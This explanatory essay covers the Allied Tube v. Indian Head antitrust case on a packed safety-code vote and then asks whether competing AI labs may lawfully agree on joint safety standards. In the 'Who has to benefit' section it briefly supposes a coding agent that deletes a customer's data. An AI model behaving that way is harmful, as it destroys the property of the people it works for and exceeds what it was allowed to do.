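# Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) and antitrust limits on AI labs' joint safety standards

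## What happened in the 1980 vote on plastic conduit?

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered whether antitrust law applies to companies that pack a private association's meeting to keep a rival's product out of the association's safety code. Governments across the country adopted that code into law with little or no change, so the companies could argue that they had merely been lobbying, which Noerr immunity protects from antitrust liability.

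The statute at issue was Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law that forbids agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can't violate Section 1, though it may violate other antitrust provisions. Courts use two approaches to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal regardless of their actual effects or justification. The standard example is price fixing, which is illegal even if the cartel can prove its price was fair. Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, gives the example of large companies that bought up gasoline to create a price floor for their own. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires a court or jury to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Anyone whose business or property is injured by a violation can sue for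 triple the loss, according to the legal handbook chapter *Restraints of Trade*.

A product standard that competitors write together is an agreement of this kind, though it rarely looks like one. A list of acceptable types of pipe excludes every other type, and if builders and inspectors follow the list, the maker of an unlisted pipe loses customers who never had the chance to compare it with the alternatives. Fredric Yerman, who argued for the plastics manufacturer in the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), called private standard-setting groups "walking conspiracies", but he did not ask the justices to abolish them. An article on the legal site JD Supra points out that standards also give buyers information they would struggle to get on their own, and can raise quality. Because of those benefits, courts generally judge private standard-setting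 under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright.

Much of American industry depends on this tolerance. More than 420 private organizations had issued some 32,000 standards, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the Department of Justice and the FTC filed in 1986 while the case was on appeal.

### The association and its code

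The code in this case was the National Electrical Code, published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit whose roughly 31,500 members represented industry, labor, insurers, firefighters, medicine, academia and government. The code includes rules on what kinds of tubing may carry wires through a building. It is a model code, so it has no legal force until a state or city enacts it.

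Most states and surveyed cities adopted the National Electrical Code with few or no changes. The Second Circuit's *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), the federal appeals court's ruling in the case, gives the results of a survey that Allied ran in June 1982. Of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia), 26 had adopted the code unchanged and another 19 had adopted it with amendments, on average to 12 of its 114 articles. Of the 495 cities that answered, 232 had adopted the code unchanged and 256 had made light amendments. All 50 states now use it, according to the Steel Tube Institute's *2026 National Electrical Code® (NEC®) Changes*.

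A manufacturer whose product was missing from the code could not sell it in most of the places where the code was law. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission noted that private testing laboratories also used the code as a basis for their safety labels, so exclusion could reduce sales even where the law permitted the product.

The association revised the code every three years. A proposal went first to a code-making panel of technical experts, on which no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats. If the panel approved the proposal, members commented on it and the panel reconsidered it with their comments in mind. If the panel approved it again, it went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of those present decided. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote at the meeting, and the one-third cap did not apply. The losing side could appeal to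 the association's Standards Council and then to its Board of Directors. It could also ask for a tentative interim amendment, which, after a fresh review, would put the proposal into the code until the next edition.

### The vote of May 20, 1980

Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made conduit out of polyvinyl chloride (PVC). It claimed that this tubing was more pliable than steel, cost less to install and was less prone to short circuits. Allied Tube & Conduit was the largest American producer of the steel conduit that Carlon hoped to displace. A serious worry about PVC was that it can give off toxic smoke when it burns, which is especially dangerous in a high-rise. The trial judge later told the jury that this concern had a scientific basis and that both sides acknowledged disagreement about it.

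Carlon submitted its proposal, Article 331, on September 18, 1978, together with a fact-finding report from the testing body Underwriters Laboratories. The panel rejected the proposal at first, then reversed itself in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. The members still had to vote, and the association scheduled that vote for its May 1980 meeting in Boston.

Allied started gathering votes in January 1980. On January 30, the steel conduit section of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, met to discuss the matter. At that meeting and another in February, everyone agreed to bring as many voters to Boston as possible. Allied pledged at least 100 and recruited 155, including executives, sales agents, the agents' employees and the national sales director's wife. It spent over $100,000 on their memberships, registration and attendance, or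 roughly $650 a vote. Other steel companies recruited and paid for voters in the same way, bringing the total to 230.

Carlon planned to send four people to the meeting. H. F. van der Voort, who ran its campaign for the code change, apparently believed that the rules did not allow a motion from the floor to send the article back to the panel. He did warn of a "blatant attack by the steel industry" on PVC conduit, according to the minutes of the PVC Safety Group (1980), a plastics industry committee that met in Cleveland on April 17. The committee planned a written rebuttal to a research report that the steel conduit makers had paid for, and van der Voort was to contact the fire marshals and the association's health care section. As far as the minutes show, nobody suggested bringing voters. On or about the next day, he learned that the rules did allow the motion, but the Second Circuit found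 that the 30-day rule had by then made it too late to enroll anyone new.

In Boston, Allied's people sat according to a detailed seating chart. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote, and Allied supplied box lunches so that nobody had to leave. Few of the recruits had the technical papers, and none spoke against the article. A voice vote on the motion to return Article 331 to the panel was inconclusive, but the motion passed in a standing vote, 394 to 390. Allied then kept its voters in their seats until two in the morning, when the members approved the whole code without Article 331.

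The motion passed by four votes, 394 to 390. It would have lost 389 to 390 if five of the 230 voters the steel companies brought, about 2 percent, had stayed home, or 391 to 393 if three had switched sides. The table below assumes that all 230 were in the hall and voted for the motion, as they had come to do.

| Who stays away | For returning the article | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the actual vote) | 394 | 390 |
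| Allied's 155 | 239 | 390 |
| The other steel companies' 75 | 319 | 390 |
| All 230 | 164 | 390 |

On these figures, about 70 percent of the other 554 voters sided with Carlon. Even with all of Allied's own recruits, the motion would have fallen 71 votes short without the people its competitors brought. Allied therefore needed its agreement with those competitors, and a Section 1 violation requires an agreement.

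Carlon appealed at once. The Standards Council referred the appeal to the Board of Directors, which concluded that the steel side had circumvented the association's rules without violating them, and let the vote stand. In June Carlon asked for an interim amendment. Allied opposed it at every step, and a subcommittee of the board rejected it because they considered it not urgent enough. Marvin Frankel, Allied's lawyer, told the Supreme Court that unresolved doubts about safety had also influenced the directors.

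### The verdict

Carlon sued on October 9, 1981. It also named the association as a defendant, but dropped that claim before the trial, which opened in New York in March 1985. Before the jury considered liability, Allied conceded that it had a commercial interest in keeping the tubing out of the code and that it had agreed with the other steel companies to oppose it. The jurors still had to decide whether the restraint was unreasonable. The judge instructed them on the rule of reason and gave them specific questions to answer.

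The jury sided with Allied on several questions, according to counsel and the justices at the Supreme Court argument. It found that Allied had broken no rule of the association, that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal, and that the vote alone had not settled whether the tubing would get into the code. It also found that the steel companies were motivated at least partly by a sincere belief that the product was unsafe. Yet the same jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's consensus process, that packing the meeting was a substantial factor in the exclusion, and that Allied had harmed competition and unreasonably restrained trade.

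Frankel called the subversion finding "quaint". The trial judge saw no contradiction in it, because he had told the jurors that a company could comply with the letter of the rules and still subvert their spirit. Some evidence supported that reading. The Second Circuit observed that few of the recruits had the knowledge or inclination to decide for themselves, and the chairman of the association's committee to review its voting procedures testified that Allied's conduct was inconsistent with the intent of those procedures.

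Justice Antonin Scalia raised a more troublesome objection, suggesting that Section 1 is about effects on trade and that leaving a product out of the code has the same effect however the votes came about. Yerman replied that courts tolerate standards, even though some products lose out, because the process is supposed to judge products on their merits. If one side packs the meeting, a product is still excluded, but not on its merits. That seems a good answer, and it explains how a jury could credit the safety concern and still find against Allied.

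It does not establish where lawful conduct ends, however. When the bench pressed him for a cutoff, Yerman said that if Allied had brought ten people where it normally brought five, there would probably have been no lawsuit. He also thought that telephoning existing members and urging them to turn out would probably not have been subversion. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had earlier said that presenting accurate technical information about the dangers of a competitor's product would generally be lawful under the rule of reason. Much conduct falls between that and subsidizing 230 voters, and on Yerman's account a jury would have to decide each case on its evidence.

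The jury awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which trebling raises to $11.4 million before attorney's fees. The award covered only the harm that the exclusion itself caused, through the stigma of being left out of the code and Allied's use of that stigma in its marketing. Carlon claimed nothing for sales lost because a state or city had enacted the code, since antitrust law does not make companies pay damages for a restraint that a government validly imposes. Its claim concerned places that permitted PVC conduit anyway and places that later adopted the 1984 edition.

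Allied protested that nobody had separated the two kinds of loss. The law professor Calkins (1988), in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*, quotes the brief in which Allied objected that Carlon first raised the stigma theory at a hearing in June 1986, long after the verdict. The objection has some force, because the complaint, as Frankel read it to the justices, referred to the code's adoption by states and municipalities. The trial judge threw out the verdict on the ground of Noerr immunity. But the Second Circuit restored it in April 1987 and held that the judge had instructed the jury on the narrower stigma theory. The Supreme Court, as Calkins reports, accepted that version.

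The 1984 edition of the code allowed Carlon's tubing in buildings of up to three stories, so the vote kept it out for one edition, about three years. The delay was costly because the product was new, with Carlon dating its introduction to 1980. Frankel took the three-story limit as a sign that the safety doubts had been genuine, while Yerman told the justices that the association had dropped the limit in 1987. Both can be true. *NFPA Board Hears Appeals*, in the trade magazine EC&M, describes a later dispute in which Allied appealed against the tubing's use in places such as restaurants and hotel meeting rooms. By then, its use in high-rises, behind walls or ceilings with a 15-minute rating, was already traditional.

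The association amended its rules as a direct result of the vote. Its present procedure is much harder to exploit, though some of the changes may not stem from the 1980 vote. New members must now wait 180 days before they can vote (Hoey, 2021, *Register by to become an NFPA Member and vote*). At the 2024 meeting, the NFPA told members that their votes are only recommendations to the Standards Council (NFPA, 2024). Trade groups still organize openly for these meetings. In its *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026), the NFSA gives the fire sprinkler industry's voting recommendations for June 2026 and urges every eligible member to take part.

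## What did the Supreme Court decide, and what did it leave open?

Allied's best chance of escaping the verdict was Noerr immunity, named after *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). In that case, railroads competing with truckers for long-distance freight ran a publicity campaign to turn the public against trucks and passed off some of it as the work of independent citizens and civic groups. Pennsylvania's governor then vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks.

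The truckers sued and won at trial. According to Calkins, the judge refused to award damages for the veto but gave the truckers' trade association $217,358, before trebling, for what it had spent on publicity to defend itself. A unanimous Supreme Court overturned that award. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Congress meant the Sherman Act to regulate business, not politics, and that reading it otherwise would raise a constitutional problem because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. The campaign had hurt the truckers' standing with their customers, but Black considered this harm "incidental" to the lobbying and reasoned that if it created liability, hardly anyone could safely run a publicity campaign. He left an exception for a campaign that is a "mere sham", where the lobbying is only a cover for an attempt to hurt a competitor directly.

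The Court later extended the immunity to lobbying of the executive branch (1965) and to proceedings before agencies and courts (1972).

### Was lobbying the code's authors a way to lobby government?

Allied argued that it had done what the railroads did, but more directly. "The road to Albany, Phoenix and Sacramento begins at the NFPA," Allied wrote in its brief. Since most states enacted the code more or less as written, it argued, lobbying them one at a time would be "largely futile". At the U.S. Supreme Court argument, Allied's lawyer, Frankel, added that the railroads had also worked indirectly, through public opinion, and had obtained only one veto, whereas the electrical code became law directly. A justice objected that the code became law only after legislatures decided to enact it. Frankel answered that the same was true of the laws the railroads wanted.

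The trial judge, John Sprizzo, accepted the argument. He found that the association's decision would be "largely determinative of what the legislatures do" and set the verdict aside.

The Second Circuit reversed the district judge. It reasoned that, unlike legislators, who answer to voters, members of a private association answer to nobody outside it, so the public has less protection if they act in their own interest. The judges also saw no principled way to decide how many governments must adopt a code, or how faithfully, before its authors count as a kind of legislature. And they thought Allied could have lobbied the states and cities directly, because over half of those in Allied's own survey had either amended the code or declined to adopt it. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the places that amended the code changed little of it, so a company that lost at the association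 was unlikely to win locally.

A better argument was that the private dealings behind a proposal are separate from the proposal. In an earlier case, AT&T filed an anticompetitive tariff with the Federal Communications Commission and claimed immunity for it. The Second Circuit rejected the claim because AT&T had made the decision itself and only reported it to the government.

The judges also relied on *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), in which the Supreme Court had called standard-setting bodies "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive" behavior. The society's boiler code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. According to the Court's opinion, McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades until Hydrolevel entered in the mid-1960s with a different version. The society's lawyer told the Court that in March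 1971 a McDonnell & Miller vice president, a long-time member of the society, met in a hotel with another long-time member, an executive at a boiler insurer. A misinterpretation of the code followed, which hurt Hydrolevel's product.

Six justices held the society itself liable, though it was a non-profit and had not authorized the scheme. *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability*, a law journal comment on the case, explains that the Court based its decision on apparent authority: outsiders could reasonably think that the members spoke for the society. Yerman, Carlon's lawyer, said that nobody in *Hydrolevel* had mentioned Noerr, even though 46 states had adopted the boiler code.

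### The ruling of June 1988

The Supreme Court affirmed the Second Circuit by seven votes to two. It first reasoned that if a restraint on trade results from valid government action, the people who asked for that action have absolute immunity.

This rule did not defeat Carlon's claim, because Carlon had limited it to the stigma of exclusion. The association counted as private because no government had given it official authority, its members did not answer to the public, and many of them had money at stake. A defendant is immune for harm from this kind of private action only if the harm is "incidental" to a valid effort to influence government. Whether an effort is valid depends on its "context and nature".

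The majority agreed with Allied that lobbying a private association may often be the most effective way to influence legislation, and that Noerr can sometimes protect it. *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Mfg., Inc* (1991), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, includes this concession and quotes the ruling at length. But the railroads in Noerr had campaigned in "the open political arena". Allied had brought in voters and decided the matter itself, inside a body of buyers, sellers and other interested parties. The majority called this "commercial activity with a political impact".

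Allied's compliance with the association's rules did not help it either. The majority wrote that an association "cannot validate the anticompetitive activities of its members" by adopting rules without adequate safeguards. Otherwise, competitors could adopt lax rules and then defend themselves by showing that they had followed them.

The holding is narrow. A party with an economic interest in the outcome has no Noerr immunity if it "exercises decisionmaking authority" in formulating a product standard for a private association of market participants. It loses immunity only for the effect that the standard has "of its own force in the marketplace". In a footnote, the majority said that many standard-setting bodies consist of experts with no economic interest in suppressing competition, and that it was not removing Noerr's protection from all of them. It also distinguished exercising decision-making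 authority and market power from "mere attempts to persuade an independent decisionmaker".

### Justice White's dissent

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the majority had relied on a phrase instead of stating a rule. White wrote that conduct that is part of a larger design to influence legislation either is immune or isn't. He saw "no workable boundaries" in repeatedly declaring that everything depends on "the context and nature of" the activity. Calkins, who welcomed other parts of the opinion, counted five uses of the phrase and agreed that they did little to establish clear guidelines.

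The objection has practical weight. The companies that know most about a product's dangers often sell competing products. This gives them a motive to pay for tests and send engineers to meetings, but less reason to do so if a jury may later award triple damages because it dislikes their methods, a risk they can avoid by keeping quiet about dangers such as toxic smoke. Allied also had support from parties that did not sell steel conduit. The State of Illinois warned the justices that the Second Circuit's decision endangered governments' reliance on model codes for this reason, and four organizations of fire and building officials filed a brief on Allied's side.

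White also had a fair complaint that the Court was inconsistent. It denied immunity to Allied, which had stayed within the association's rules, even though the railroads in *Noerr* had kept theirs after deceiving the public.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a much simpler test, under which antitrust law would apply to all harm that lobbying causes directly rather than through government action. That test would have been clearer than "context and nature", but it is hard to reconcile with *Noerr*, where the truckers suffered direct harm and still lost. The majority's distinction between persuading a decision-maker and being one seems to merit more attention than the phrase White attacked. It explains why the railroads won and Allied lost, and it gives companies at least some idea of what they may do.

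### Persuasion and packing at the oral argument

The justices had tested that distinction in February 1988. Justice Scalia asked Yerman to suppose that the steel companies had not stacked the meeting but had only shared their information and tried, as eloquently as they could, to convince the members that the tubing was dangerous. Yerman said that there would be no violation, even if the companies turned out to be wrong.

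Another question was about motive. Yerman said he "would have a problem" if the companies gave their views in order to suppress competition, but his example was a conspiracy to submit data known to be incorrect. When the bench pressed him on correct data, he said he had no problem at all, even if the companies talked to one another first and their motives were plainly commercial. O'Connor asked whether they could jointly publish a pamphlet, and he told her that they could and that this sort of thing went on every day.

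On this account, self-interest does not make accurate information unlawful. Scalia saw some social good in the arrangement, which he described as "harnessing the power of greed" to keep unsafe products off the market. Yerman replied that, for almost any product, a company can find one scientist with doubts, and that if a sincere doubt were enough, the company could then bring all the votes it could pay for and "forget the Sherman Act".

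Yerman was less convincing on what counts as packing. Chief Justice William Rehnquist observed that if the answer is always a matter of degree, every case goes to a jury and no defendant can win before trial. Scalia wanted a rule that would let participants know in advance what exposes them to treble damages. Yerman conceded that the line was not easy to draw. He argued instead that such cases are hard to prove and that Allied had gone far beyond anything the association had seen.

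Frankel also faced a difficult question near the end of his time, when a justice asked whether Noerr would apply if the steel companies had lobbied the association into giving them a veto over any change in specifications. Frankel admitted that he was not arguing that it would. He called this case "utterly different" because the association's higher bodies could review the vote and overturn it. But a company with a veto no longer has to persuade anyone, and after conceding that point, Frankel had to argue that 230 recruited votes did not amount to control of a meeting decided by four votes.

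### Losing immunity and breaking the law

Noerr immunity is a defense, and a plaintiff who defeats it must still prove that an agreement unreasonably restrained trade. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that had happened in Allied's case. It had agreed to consider the question but dismissed that part of the appeal, as the First Circuit's *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988) notes. The finding that Allied broke the law rests on the jury's verdict and the Second Circuit's decision to uphold it.

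Allied argued that a company should not be liable if it acts partly out of genuine concern for safety, the association's rules prevent commercial domination and give everyone a fair hearing, and objective evidence supports the resulting standard. The Second Circuit answered that Allied had violated the integrity of the process. It added, citing a price-fixing case, that the "objective validity" of a restraint has never been a defense. The comparison is loose, since price fixing is illegal per se and the jury had judged Allied under the rule of reason.

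Two other appeals courts showed in the same year how much a plaintiff has to prove. The Fifth Circuit decided *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988) a week before the Supreme Court's ruling. Consolidated had invented a cheaper way to make sucker rods, the long steel rods that work the pumps in oil wells. It applied in June 1981 for the right to mark them with the institute's monogram, which buyers valued, but the institute didn't grant it until April 1983.

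The Fifth Circuit held that even an unjustified refusal to certify a product does not by itself violate Section 1. No law required the monogram, and nobody forced buyers to insist on it. Consolidated sold nearly 12 million feet of rod without it in 1981. The committee that doubted the design was made up of companies that bought sucker rods and had no motive to drive a cheap supplier out of business. Standard-setters sometimes make mistakes, the court said, and if every mistake led to a trial, federal courts would become "boards of automatic review" for their committees.

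*Clamp-All* is closer to the facts of Boston. An engineering society's subcommittee was drafting a standard for pipe couplings and had recommended a version that suited Clamp-All, a small producer. A trade association of pipe makers wrote to urge its members to attend the next meeting. Six members were among the sixteen people present, and the subcommittee switched to the association's proposal. The society ultimately adopted no standard.

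Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion for the First Circuit. He held that Clamp-All would have to show, at a minimum, that the pipe makers had used unfair or improper means to block a standard that would have helped it. Urging members to attend was neither unfair nor improper. The pipe makers had complied with the letter and the spirit of the society's rules, whereas Allied had hired enough lay voters to give it unfair weight. Yerman had given much the same answer when a justice asked about telephoning existing members. The First Circuit's decision also eases Rehnquist's worry about juries, because both defendants won without a jury verdict.

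### When government causes the harm

Elhauge (1992), in *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity*, treats *Allied Tube* as the first of three cases in which the Supreme Court tried to replace a confusing set of older exceptions. In the second, lawyers in Washington refused court appointments to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. An appeals court denied them immunity under *Allied Tube* but overturned the finding that they had broken the law. In 1990, the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se.

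The third, *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), strengthened the absolute half of the doctrine. The Court refused to make an exception even when officials allegedly conspired with a private company to stifle the company's competitor, because judges would have to investigate why the government made its decision.

That refusal decided the outcome of *Sessions Tank Liners*, the case that had divided the lower courts before 1988. Sessions repaired leaking underground fuel tanks by lining them with epoxy, while Joor made new steel tanks. Joor's president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for a subcommittee that was revising a model fire code for the Western Fire Chiefs Association. At its last meeting, he waited until the lining companies' representatives had left, then moved to require that leaking tanks be removed from the ground. He told the subcommittee that lining would void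 a tank's safety certification, which he knew to be false. The motion passed unanimously about an hour after the subject first came up. Fire officials began refusing permits, and Sessions's business fell sharply.

In 1987 the Ninth Circuit had largely sided with Joor. The Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration after *Allied Tube*, and in 1991 the trial court found Joor liable. But the Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment over one dissent in *Sessions Tank Liners Inc v. Joor Manufacturing Inc* (1994). Sessions had proved only losses from permits that officials refused, and had no evidence that customers stayed away where lining remained legal. Because government action had caused the harm, Joor had absolute immunity no matter how badly Robbins had behaved.

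So a company whose president lied to a code-writing committee paid nothing, while Allied, whose safety concern the jury had found partly sincere, owed treble damages. This result follows from the Supreme Court's first step, but it means much depends on which losses a plaintiff can prove.

The reversal also left open how *Allied Tube* applies to a body whose voters have no commercial stake. The Supreme Court had pointed to the fire chiefs as an example, because only public officials could vote at the two decisive stages of their process. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California concluded that this did not protect Joor, because Robbins had really made the decision. He had drafted the provision, the subcommittee treated him as its technical expert, and the officials who voted afterwards had neither the time nor the knowledge to question it. On that view, a company can hold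 decision-making authority without a vote in the final body, as long as everyone defers to its expert. The narrower reading of the footnote is that Robbins was persuading independent officials, even if he did so dishonestly. The Ninth Circuit did not have to choose between these views.

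## When may competing AI developers agree on a safety standard?

Competing AI companies that vote on their own safety standard would probably, like Allied, have no *Noerr* immunity for the harm the standard does in the market, so they would have to defend the agreement itself. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe 2021) quotes at length the passage of *Allied Tube* that helps them most. In it, the Supreme Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain types of products, but said that private safety standards can have "significant procompetitive advantages". The standards must rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments", and the procedures must stop members with an economic interest in stifling competition from biasing the result.

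O'Keefe calls the passage dicta, meaning remarks that weren't necessary to decide the case. The justices were deciding whether Allied had immunity, so later courts may find their views on good standards persuasive but don't have to follow them. Even if a court followed the passage, it would still have to weigh any advantages of a standard that meets both conditions against the harm.

### A ban on unsafe AI as professional ethics

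O'Keefe proposed a professional body for AI engineers rather than companies, comparable to the American Medical Association, with a code of ethics that forbids members to build unsafe AI. An agreement among competitors to refuse to make a product is usually illegal per se. He argued that courts might instead review this ban under the rule of reason if a professional body issued it, if it did not directly affect price or the level of output, and if it was meant to correct a market failure. In his view, the market failure is that AI engineers know far better than their clients whether a system is safe.

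In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a minimum fee schedule for lawyers was illegal price fixing and refused to exempt the professions from antitrust law. But it added in a footnote that their "public service aspect" might justify treating some practices differently. *California Dental Assn. v. FTC* (1999) concerned a dental association's code of ethics that restricted advertisements promising low prices. The majority thought the restriction might plausibly help competition, because patients struggle to check such claims or judge the quality of dental work. It therefore required a full rule-of-reason inquiry instead of a "quick look". The Federalist Society's *Increasing The FTC'S Burden* describes a quick look as a review in which a court first screens the claimed benefits for plausibility and investigates further only if they pass. Justice Breyer disagreed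 with the majority and would have upheld the FTC's decision against the dentists.

O'Keefe's closest analogy is *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). The association had told doctors not to associate professionally with anyone whose methods lacked a scientific basis, and applied this rule to chiropractors. An appeals court held that the doctors' stated concern for patients raised questions delicate and novel enough "to escape per se treatment". O'Keefe also finds the engineering profession's experience somewhat reassuring. The profession's ethics board has ruled that an engineer may not drop emergency exit lights from a design to save money, and O'Keefe knew of only one antitrust challenge to an engineering code.

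He claimed only a "colorable argument" for rule-of-reason review, meaning one plausible enough to put to a court. He did not claim that the ban would survive that review or be legal. His caution was justified, because the chiropractors in *Wilk* eventually won under the rule of reason.

O'Keefe's condition about output is also harder to meet than he suggests. A ban on unsafe AI reduces the output of unsafe AI to zero. He replies in a footnote that the condition concerns nonzero levels of output, because producers can't profit from the price of something they have stopped making. But they can profit from the price of whatever replaces it. Allied, for example, wanted builders to keep buying steel conduit instead of plastic.

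### Public safety as a defense

The main obstacle to an agreement on a safety standard is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the one challenge O'Keefe knew of. The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to bid too low and then do inferior work, endangering the public.

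The trial court rejected this defense without determining whether it was true, and the Supreme Court approved. It held that under the rule of reason, courts consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm. An industry that considers competition dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

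O'Keefe notes that the society's defense closely resembles a common argument for restraint among AI labs, that competition over capabilities leads them to invest too little in safety. A court that followed the engineers' case would not consider whether that argument is correct.

Stevens still accepted that ethical norms may promote competition. He mentioned in a footnote that courts had upheld some safety-related marketing restraints, provided they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public from harm or the seller from liability. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Rehnquist, wanted to leave more room for professional rules that reduce competition overall.

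The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) suggests that rule-of-reason review may not help AI developers much. The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson. They agreed not to send x-rays to insurers, who used them to check whether a treatment was necessary. The Court declined to apply the per se rule but condemned the agreement under the rule of reason without "any great difficulty". The dentists argued that insurers who relied on x-rays alone would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court replied that this argument, like the engineers', assumed that customers who get the information they want will choose badly. It added that the dentists had not proved any harm to patients.

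These decisions don't rule out safety standards, but they restrict how companies can justify them. If several labs adopt a test because customers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, they can argue, as the California dentists did, that they are helping the market work. If they adopt the same test because competition would otherwise tempt them all to cut corners on safety, they are making the engineers' argument and will probably lose. People at the labs may well believe both reasons, and a plaintiff's lawyer would search their emails for the second.

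### Who has to benefit

O'Keefe concedes that the market failure he relies on does not include the risk that unsafe AI imposes on the public. He writes that *California Dental* requires the benefits to go to consumers.

This may be the most difficult requirement for AI. Some dangers fall on the customer. A coding agent that deletes a company's data harms the customer paying for it, so a test for that fault is useful to buyers. But a law firm that uses a model to review contracts gains almost nothing from a test showing that the model won't help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards against such help make the model refuse more requests, the firm gets a slightly worse product. The test and safeguards mainly benefit the potential victims of an attack, most of whom aren't customers.

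In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked the Justice Department and the FTC to take third parties into account. He argued that shared safety baselines may lead companies to bear costs they would otherwise impose on third parties, and that antitrust law should not penalize such baselines unless safety is a pretext for a cartel or for excluding rivals. His position is sensible, but he was commenting on guidance the agencies had not yet decided to write, and a rival can sue regardless of the agencies' views.

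*Allied Tube* may offer some support for counting safety benefits to people other than the buyer. Contractors often buy a building's electrical conduit, but toxic smoke from a fire endangers the occupants. In the passage O'Keefe quotes, the Court described safety standards as potentially good for competition without asking whether the people they protect are the ones who pay. One can object that occupants eventually pay for the conduit through the price of the building, whereas not everyone a pandemic might kill pays for AI. A court could rely on the passage to count public safety, but it would have to explain why the engineers' case did not rule this out.

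### Companies are not a profession

O'Keefe's argument has another problem for the labs. He quotes a summary of the doctrine in which professionals get this leniency "unlike ordinary businesses", and he suggests that engineers may have no financial interest in a ban on unsafe AI. But five competing labs are ordinary businesses with a large financial interest, and some of their engineers may own shares in them, so an association of labs could hardly rely on the *Goldfarb* footnote.

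Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards that manufacturers set together. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About “Product-Fixing” Risk* (2025) contrasts two cases. Macaroni makers agreed to use an inferior blend of wheat so that they would not bid up the price of a better kind in short supply, and an appeals court held this illegal per se. German carmakers allegedly exchanged sensitive technical data and agreed to use only certain technical solutions, but a federal court in California declined to apply the per se rule because standard-setting is usually lawful. The macaroni makers had agreed to make their product worse to save money, and AI labs that agreed to leave out an expensive safeguard would be doing much the same, even if they called the result a safety standard.

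The law firm was responding to Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who said on June 24, 2025 that the division was watching for "product-fixing". She meant rivals agreeing on which product features the market will or will not get, according to *US DOJ on lookout for cases of ‘product-fixing,’ non-price restraints, Kallay says* (Vasant, 2025). Kallay distinguished this from proper standard-setting, which she said must leave companies free to make products that don't meet the standard, balance groups with different interests, and follow established, published procedures.

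Courts are more lenient than Kallay. Cleary Gottlieb observes that they often apply the rule of reason to standards that fail her conditions, and that the Indiana dentists' rule probably failed all three. Her list is better read as advice on avoiding an investigation. In a speech that September, *'That's What F/RANDs Are For' and Antitrust Implications When They're Gone*, Kallay also criticized closed consortia whose dominant members use their own standards to entrench themselves. She was talking about patents, but the description would fit a safety standard that a few leading labs wrote in private.

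Her condition that standards be voluntary is awkward for AI safety. Labs may want a common standard because none of them will hold back unless the others do, and a voluntary standard can't guarantee that the others will.

### What Congress gives standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects certain joint ventures, and Congress extended it to standards bodies in 2004. Under the U.S. Code, courts must judge a standards body's work under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting on a standard, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss rather than triple that amount. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains that the rule of reason applies automatically, while the limit on damages depends on the filing. To qualify, a body must have open and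 balanced procedures that include due process, appeals and consensus.

Participating companies do not share this protection. The statutory definition of a standards body excludes "the parties participating" in it. A separate provision preserves the liability of participants whose business is likely to benefit directly from the standard. Congress found that standards bodies themselves have nothing to gain from antitrust violations, but a company like Allied can gain from them.

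The NFPA filed a notification in October 2024, according to PolicyRisk's *Fire Codes Get Legal Shield from Antitrust Scrutiny*. If the events of 1980 happened again and a jury held both defendants liable, the NFPA would be liable for only the $3.8 million in actual damages, before interest and costs, while Allied would still be liable for three times that amount, $11.4 million.

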